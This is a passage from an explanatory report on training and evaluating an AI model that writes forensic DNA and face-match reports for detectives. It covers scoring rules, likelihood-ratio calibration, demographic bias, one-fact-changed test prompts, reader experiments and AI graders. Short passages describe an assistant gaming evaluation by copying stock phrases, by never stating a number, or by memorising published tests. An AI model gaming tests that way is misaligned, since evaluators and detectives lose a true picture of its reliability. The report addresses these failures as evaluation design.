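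Developers should base the training reward on a proper scoring rule, never on calibration error alone. An assistant that told every detective "database matches like this are right 30% of the time" could be well calibrated across a year of cases without helping them tell a strong case from a weak one.

### Phrases without reasoning

An assistant might learn that good reports contain sentences like "about nine other people would match" and write them regardless of what the file contains. Trainers can discourage this by including pairs of simulated cases that differ in one number, so that an assistant loses points for copying the usual sentence. It is harder to tell whether an assistant that passes has learned to reason or only to imitate the results of reasoning.

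Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, studied this in the models from the flight game. They found patterns in the model's internal activity that corresponded to beliefs about the user, such as a preference for low prices. Then they inserted a different belief and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should under Bayes' rule and stayed the same otherwise. The version of Gemma trained to copy the Bayesian program responded correctly 77% of the time, compared with 52%, close to chance, for the version trained to copy the right answers.

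So imitation can partly teach a model to form something like a belief and act on it. This is another reason to train on calculated probabilities instead of simple answers. However, the result comes from small models that answered without writing out their reasoning, and a model that writes it out may behave differently.

### Cases unlike the training set

Training usually helps less on unfamiliar problems. The model trained by Damani and colleagues had a calibration error of 0.03 on familiar questions and 0.21 on unfamiliar ones. In a separate experiment with mathematics, the researchers first showed a model 500 worked examples of how to analyse uncertainty. This gave the best calibration on other subjects, but accuracy there was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the examples, possibly because the model had lost some of what it had learned earlier.

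Even a change in the question can reduce the benefit of training. Sun and colleagues trained one model to state a probability and then use it to make a decision. It did well when they tested it in the same way, but gained less when they asked for the decision alone. A detective may well ask whether he can arrest a suspect without first asking for a probability.

The simulation can also introduce errors. If no simulated suspect has a brother, the assistant has no reason to learn to ask about brothers. If the developers assume that laboratories produce a false match once in 10,000 comparisons and the true rate is one in 100, an assistant that was perfectly calibrated in training can be badly wrong in practice. Lund and Iyer's objection to an expert's likelihood ratio applies here too, because the assistant's probabilities would depend on assumptions that its users never saw. The developers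 should publish the ranges they used in the simulation, and the assistant should say when a case falls outside them.

### Would a calculator and a template do better?

The formula for a simple DNA search fits on one line, so it may seem wasteful to teach it to a language model. The assistant could instead pass the figures to a calculator and put the result into a template written by experts. Nobody appears to have compared the two approaches for match reports.

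The flight experiments provide some evidence for each. Qiu and colleagues found that the models generally did better when they stated the user's preferences and a separate program worked out the recommendation. But real people did not always choose according to their stated preferences. With those users, the trained models did better than the purely Bayesian program, whose assumptions no longer held.

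| Task | Calculator and template | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Exact for the figures entered | Usually right, with occasional slips |
| Finding the figures in a police file | Someone else has to do it | Can do it, but may confuse one figure with another |
| A missing figure | Can refuse to continue | May guess unless it has learned to ask |
| An unforeseen complication, such as a twin | Ignores it | May notice it, but may handle it badly |
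| The detective's follow-up questions | Cannot answer them | Can answer them, well or badly |
| Review before use | Experts can approve every sentence | Experts can only check samples |

A calculator doesn't protect against wrong inputs. If an assistant mistook the burglary's pool of one million people for the number of people still untested, the calculator would return 50% instead of 10%, and the template would present that figure with no sign of the error. The report should therefore list the inputs in plain words so a detective can spot the mistake.

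*Large Language Bayes* describes a more flexible calculator. A language model turns an informal description of a problem into many formal models, a program solves each one approximately, and the method takes a weighted average of the results. This avoids relying on a single interpretation of the problem, but the average could hide that the answer depends on the population, which a detective needs to know. If half the models assumed two million possible sources and half assumed ten million, an equal weighting would give 30% again.

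Developers can combine the two approaches. The calculator would produce the probabilities, and a template would supply the main finding, which people are most likely to copy and pass on. The assistant would read the file, ask for missing figures, point out complications and answer questions. Developers could train it to do this with the same simulated searches, scoring the reader's belief after the whole conversation. A laboratory that reports only routine DNA hits might need only the calculator and template. They would help less with face searches, because the calculator needs a likelihood ratio and there is often no valid one.

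## How can an assistant's match reports be tested?

A report can mislead a detective because the matching system's figure is wrong, because the assistant misuses a sound figure, or because the detective misreads a sound report. Each problem needs its own test, and an assistant could do well on one test and fail the others.

| Test | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons with known answers | The matching system's likelihood ratios are about right for material like that tested | Whether the assistant uses them properly |
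| Prompts that differ in one fact | The text follows from the facts in the file | Whether those facts are right, and whether readers understand the text |
| An experiment with readers | People like the participants reach roughly the right belief | Whether detectives would do the same with a real suspect |

Forensic scientists already run the first kind. The designs below for the other two are proposals.

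### Scoring the likelihood ratios

To test a matching system, researchers run it on pairs of images or samples whose true sources they know. They then look at the likelihood ratio (*LR*) it gives each pair. The usual summary is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr:

*Cllr* = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/*LR*) over same-source pairs + average of log₂(1 + *LR*) over different-source pairs]

The first average is small when same-source pairs get high ratios, and the second is small when different-source pairs get low ones. A perfect system scores 0. A system that gives every pair a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged and scores 1, because every logarithm is log₂ 2. A detective who starts from even odds would do better to ignore a system that scores above 1.

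The penalty grows with the size of the mistake. If two photographs show different people, the penalty is 1.6 for a ratio of 2 and 6.7 for a ratio of 100. Cllr is also a proper score, so exaggerating the ratios worsens the expected score.

*An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science* (Van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 136 publications on automated systems. The published values of log likelihood ratio cost for face comparison ranged from 0.12 to 1.662. The reviewers could not determine what counts as a good value because researchers had tested their systems on different images, and the value depends heavily on the images.

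### A good score can hide a bad search

Cllr measures how well the ratios work when the prior odds are 1 to 1. The prior odds after a search are far lower, so testers should recalculate the cost for those odds. If *O* is the prior odds and *π* is the same thing written as a probability, then:

*cost* = *π* × average of log₂(1 + 1/(*LR* × *O*)) + (1 − *π*) × average of log₂(1 + *LR* × *O*)

The first average again covers same-source pairs and the second different-source pairs. At even odds, the formula gives Cllr.

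In an invented example, a system gives a ratio of one million to every same-person pair and to one in 10,000 different-person pairs, and a ratio of zero to all other pairs. Its Cllr is about 0.001, which looks almost perfect, but a search of a million strangers would give about 100 of them a ratio of one million. The correct ratio for that result is 10,000. A detective who starts from odds of 1 to a million should finish at 1 to 100, but the system's figure would lead to even odds. At those prior odds, the system's penalty is nearly five times that of a system that always reports 1.

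*Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (2026) tested a real system with the same problem. Its Cllr was 0.0225, yet it did worse than always reporting a ratio of 1 when the prior odds were about 1 to 1,000 or lower. The prior odds in the burglary were 1 to 10 million. At such low odds, a few badly wrong ratios can decide the test result, so testers need very many different-source pairs.

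### Tests that resemble the case

*Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (Geradts, 2026) tested eight face recognition systems, including a commercial one that forensic laboratories use, on computer-generated images of 4,991 invented people. The same people appeared in every kind of image.

| Images | Best Cllr | Commercial system | Worst Cllr |
|---|---|---|---|
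| Good pictures of everyday scenes | 0.090 | 0.115 | 0.197 |
| Simulated security camera stills | 0.115 | 0.127 | 0.204 |
| Simulated video | 0.347 | 0.347 | 0.500 |

The worst system on good pictures did better than the best system on video, so a system's score on good pictures is a poor guide to how well it would do in a case like Robert Dillon's.

An overall score can also hide errors that affect some people more than others. On the stills and video, converting everyone's scores to ratios in the same way made the evidence look too strong for South Asian, Southeast Asian and Afro-Caribbean faces and too weak for European ones. The most and least affected groups differed by a factor of more than five. In tests on real photographs, the ratios were also too high for Indian faces and too low for White ones, although the size of the error varied with the photographs. Geradts recommends reporting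 results separately for each group and type of image.

Testers also need to know which images the software left out. With its default settings, the commercial system found no face in 22% of the images, mostly those with small faces from cameras. Dropping these from the test would have removed many of the hardest cases. An assistant should also ask whether anyone has enhanced the picture, because *Improved likelihood ratios for face recognition in surveillance video* reports that sharpening faces with an AI program called CodeFormer made Cllr worse.

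The size of the search matters most when a human examiner checks the top candidate, because a wrong candidate will be one of the closest lookalikes in the database. Ypma (2024), in *Evidential strength of categorical expert witness statements*, calculated likelihood ratios from large tests of examiners. Firearms examiners reported a match in 1,076 of 1,429 comparisons with the right gun and in 20 of 2,891 with a wrong one, a ratio of about 109. For fingerprints, the ratio was 376. Ypma notes that if all the errors occurred in the hardest 1% of different-source comparisons, counting only those comparisons would make the ratio 100 times lower, reducing 376 to less than 4. The real drop would probably be smaller, because the fingerprint test already used difficult prints. But a test of examiners who check search results should use wrong candidates from searches of a similar size, since randomly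 chosen ones are too easy to reject.

Examiners' wording needs checking too. In *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?*, Aggadi, Moreton and Busey (2026) used the spread of examiners' answers to calculate a ratio for each pair of faces in several tests. For one pair in a European test, the ratio was about 50, but 93% of examiners chose wording that stood for a higher one. The tests included deliberately difficult images, so the gap may be smaller in easier cases. Still, an assistant that repeats an examiner's "very strong support" may be repeating an exaggeration.

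Some forensic scientists reject any likelihood ratio based on a similarity score, because a score may measure how alike two faces are but not how common such faces are. In *From specific-source feature-based to common-source score-based likelihood-ratio systems*, Vergeer (2026) argues that using such a ratio is still better than using the prior odds alone. Vergeer assumes that the ratios are well calibrated, so the tests have to establish that they are.

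Lund and Iyer object to calling a method simply "validated", because the word leaves out how many tests there were, under what conditions and with what results. Developers should give the assistant those details, so that it can tell a detective when the image in the case is worse than any in the tests.

### Changing one fact at a time

Once the figures are sound, testers can check how the assistant uses them. They write a police file, change one fact, and compare the assistant's reports on the two versions. They can take the correct answers from the burglary case. In every row below, exactly one man matches.

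| Change to the file | Correct chance that he is the source | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | |
| Police tested only this man | 9% | Rarity of the profile |
| Police searched 5 million people | 17% | Rarity of the profile |
| Police searched all ten million | Near certainty | Rarity of the profile |
| One person in a billion has the profile | 99% | Number of people still untested |
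| Each person in the pool was 10 times as likely to be the source as each person outside it | 53% | Number of untested people expected to match |
| Independent evidence made him 100 times as likely as an average untested person | 92% | Number of untested people expected to match |
| The file says "0.0001%" instead of "one in a million" | 10% | Everything |
| The detective adds "I know he did it" and no new facts | 10% | Everything |

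The advice should also change. At 10%, the detective needs other evidence first, but at 99% the report should begin with the strength of the match.

Pool size needs a second pair of prompts, because a larger pool can either lower or raise the chance that the top candidate is the source. In the earlier face search of a million people, the top candidate had a 33% chance of being the source if the source was 50% likely to be enrolled. Suppose the pool doubles, the chance of enrolment stays at 50%, the same man comes first, and the new people resemble the image about as much as the others did. His chance falls to 20%, because the same 50% is now spread over twice as many people. In the burglary, a larger pool raises the man's chance because the police have ruled out more of a fixed population. An assistant that has learned only that bigger pools make weaker matches will get the burglary pair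 wrong, even though it gets the face-search pair right.

Testers should score both the answers and the change between them. If the correct answers are 10% and 92%, an assistant that says 50% and 99% has correctly multiplied the odds by about 100, but its first answer was too high. An assistant that says 10% both times got the first answer right but ignored the new evidence. Because a model can answer the same question differently in separate conversations, testers should run each version many times before treating a difference as real.

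### Recognising a mistake by its answer

In the burglary, several common mistakes lead to different numbers, so a wrong answer often shows what went wrong.

| Answer | Likely mistake |
|---|---|
| 99.9999% | The prosecutor's fallacy, which assumes even prior odds |
| 99.999% | Multiplying the prior odds for the pool by the likelihood ratio for the man |
| 50% | Counting the one chance match expected inside the database instead of the nine outside it |
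| 1 in 10 million | Discounting the match twice |

Some prompts should be designed to elicit these mistakes. To test for the prosecutor's fallacy, testers can have the detective ask a leading question like the one in Alan Doheny's trial: "So the chance that it was anyone else is one in a million?" The assistant should say no and explain why. To test for the double discount, testers can add a laboratory's note to the file that gives the likelihood ratio as 1 after allowing for the size of the database. The correct answer is still 10%, and the assistant should explain that the laboratory's figure concerns the whole pool.

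To test how an assistant handles a score that looks like a probability, testers can write three files that are identical except that the similarity score appears as "93%", "0.93" or "930 out of 1,000". If the files include no test results for similar images, none of the reports should state a likelihood ratio or a probability that the man is the source. All three should reach the same conclusion. If the report on the "93%" file is more confident than the report on the "930 out of 1,000" file, that suggests the assistant is reacting to the percentage sign.

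An assistant could pass all these tests by never giving a number. The test set therefore needs just as many files where the detective asks for a probability and the assistant has everything it needs to calculate one. It also needs files that leave out the number of possible sources, where the assistant should ask for that number or give separate answers for several populations.

### What readers conclude

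A correct report can still leave its reader with a wrong belief. Lund and Iyer (2022), in *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication*, distinguish the message an expert sends from the message the recipient receives. Only an experiment with readers can measure the message received.

In one possible experiment, participants would play a detective with a picture of a burglar. They would be told that any of ten million men could be the burglar, with no other evidence favoring one over another, and that police had searched a database in which exactly one man scored 93 or more. They would also be told that in tests on similar images, every photograph of the right person scored that high, as did one in a million photographs of other people. Half the participants, chosen at random, would read that the database held one million of the ten million men, which makes the probability that the matched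 man is the burglar 10%. The others would read that it held nine million, which makes the probability 50%. The figures are invented and give the same answers as the DNA burglary.

The researchers would also randomly divide the participants into four groups and give each group the result in a different form, shown here for the smaller pool.

| Group | What participants see |
|---|---|
| Raw score | The search returned one man, with a similarity score of 93. |
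| Likelihood ratio | A score this high is a million times more probable if he is the burglar than if someone outside the database is. |
| Expected count | About nine of the nine million men outside the database would score this high too. |
| Conversation | The participant can question an assistant that has all the figures. |

The raw-score group cannot work out the answer, because only the other groups learn how often strangers score that high. The test includes that group to show what people conclude from the kind of message that Dillon's investigator received.

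If the conversation works best, the reason could be the dialogue or the text it produced. To tell which, a fifth group could read the final message from another participant's conversation without being able to ask questions. Any advantage of the conversation over that message would then come from the dialogue.

Morrison and colleagues advise researchers to ask the same people for their odds before and after they read about the match, and to let them type any number. Whole percentages could not record the prior odds in this case. One of the reviewers' critics replied that people are more familiar with percentages, so a short practice question on odds would be sensible. The questions should ask whether the man is the person in the picture, not whether he is guilty.

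The prior odds should be far from 1 to 1 so that researchers can detect the prosecutor's fallacy. The order of the questions can interfere with this. In the 2025 experiment by Thompson, Grady and Morrison, people first said whether the suspect was more likely, less likely or equally likely to be the speaker in a recording. Those who chose "equally likely" were never asked for a number, which may have increased the share who started from even odds.

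Morrison and colleagues also suggest asking people at the end what odds they now believe and what the odds would be if they applied the expert's ratio exactly. Someone who answers the second question correctly but gives different odds for the first has understood the figure but does not fully trust it. Better wording would not help that person, though good test results might.

The reviewers want case files with as little detail as possible, because people may react to an irrelevant fact. Such sparse files suit a first experiment but give participants little to discuss with an assistant. A second experiment could use a fuller file with an alibi, an address and a few irrelevant facts. The reviewers also recommend starting with convenient online volunteers and later testing real decision-makers in person, including groups who deliberate together.

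### Beliefs and actions

The main result would be how close each group's answers come to 10% or 50%. The share of participants whose odds are within a factor of ten of the correct ones would be more informative than an average, which a few enormous answers could distort. The difference between answers for the two pool sizes also matters, because readers who think a larger search always weakens a match will give the man a lower chance with the larger pool, when they should give him a higher one.

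Participants would then choose the next step: apply for an arrest warrant, hold a photo lineup, look for evidence that does not depend on the man's face, or drop him as a suspect. With the smaller pool, nine in ten of the men found this way are innocent. If 40% of a group would apply for a warrant at once, that group would seek to arrest about 36 innocent men for every 100 reports. Readers can use this figure to compare the formats easily without thinking about odds.

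Such an experiment needs about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the share who would seek a warrant. Testing whether the format changes people's reaction to pool size by ten percentage points takes about four times as many people in total as comparing two formats.

Recent studies come close to this design but don't answer its question. In 2025, Thompson and colleagues tested an explanation of likelihood ratios, but a human expert gave it on video and participants could not ask questions. In 2026, Suh and colleagues measured which AI assistant people preferred, but people may well prefer one that sounds certain. An older study by Bayer and colleagues, reviewed by Morrison and colleagues, gives some reason to think counts could help. Participants saw a graph relating the number of potential offenders to the probability that the suspect was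 the source, and their beliefs typically changed by about the right order of magnitude. But participants did just as well with only a scale of verbal descriptions, and Morrison and colleagues could not understand how the study had calculated its ratios.

### Real cases without an answer key

Simulated files have a correct answer because their author chose the prior odds. In a real case, sensible detectives can disagree about how much weight to give an alibi or a nearby address, but testers can still check conditional statements. For example, they can check "If nothing else links him to the burglary, the chance is 10%" without deciding how much weight the alibi deserves.

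The truth about a real case is also hard to establish. A conviction may rest partly on the match that the testers want to check, and prosecutors may drop charges against a guilty person. One solution is to mix test cases into a police force's ordinary work. Volunteers could walk past a street camera, and staff who did not know about the test could search for them in the usual way. The volunteers should be missing from the database about as often as real sources are, so that the test includes the most dangerous searches, those for someone who is not in the database.

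Developers train models on text from the web, so a published test may soon measure memory instead of reasoning. Testers can keep some types of file secret and use a program to draw new numbers for every test. They can also compare results on published and unpublished versions. Much better results on the published versions would suggest memorisation.

Images are harder to replace, but Geradts proposes using generated faces, since testers can make new ones at any time and know which images show the same invented person. A pilot with 40 items showed that generated pictures may contain readable text, accessories or flaws that give the answer away. The generator also made some groups of people look too alike, which exaggerates false matches among them. Generated faces are still useful for comparing systems, but testers should check the results against real photographs.

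### When an AI grades the reports

A program can check a probability against an answer key, but it can't easily tell whether a paragraph implies that a score is a probability, or whether a warning is clear. Experts couldn't read thousands of reports, so testers will probably use another AI model to grade them.

A model that grades the reports may share the assistant's mistakes. If both learned from texts that recommend multiplying by the size of the database, the grader could approve a report that discounts the match twice and mark down a correct one. Adding graders helps only if they make different mistakes, because several can approve the same error, just as ten face-matching networks can all choose the same lookalike.

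Testers should therefore test the grader first, on reports that experts have already marked. Suppose it passes 95% of good reports and 60% of bad ones. If only 60% of an assistant's reports are good, the grader will pass 81% of them. When testers know both of the grader's rates, they can work backwards:

*share of good reports* = (*share passed* − *share of bad reports passed*) / (*share of good reports passed* − *share of bad reports passed*)

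The corrected figure here is (0.81 − 0.60) / (0.95 − 0.60), or 60%. The correction fails if the experts' examples contain obvious errors and the assistant makes subtle ones. Experts should keep marking a random sample of the assistant's real reports, including some that the grader passed.

Narrow questions also reduce the grader's influence. A person can quickly check the answer to "Does the report state how many people the police searched?", while "Is this a good report?" leaves everything to the grader's judgement. A grader that sees the answer key and the original file has less to work out, though it can still misread them.

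### After release

Once detectives use the assistant, its developers can check its probabilities against what investigators later find. If it gives each of 100 men a 10% chance of being the source, about ten of them should turn out to be, and chance alone would rarely produce as many as 20. But police will investigate some matches more thoroughly than others, and they may never learn whether a man they stopped investigating was the source. The developers would need investigators to follow up a random sample of matches, whatever the report said, using independent evidence such as a fresh DNA sample or payment records.

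Auditors can also compare reports with the documents that police write afterwards. They could count how many warrant applications change "resembles" to "match", present a score as a probability, or leave out a fact that counted against the match. These failures would show up much sooner than wrongful arrests, which are rare and often take months to come to light.

Every change to the assistant or the matching system requires new tests. In Geradts's experiment, the system that did best on camera stills had the largest differences between ancestry groups on video. One adjustment to the scores roughly halved such differences on the generated video. But on real surveillance images, it gave 4–7% of different-person pairs a likelihood ratio above 1, which wrongly supports a match, compared with 0.5% for a simpler adjustment. A developer who checked only the differences between groups would have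 released the version that wrongly supported a match more often.
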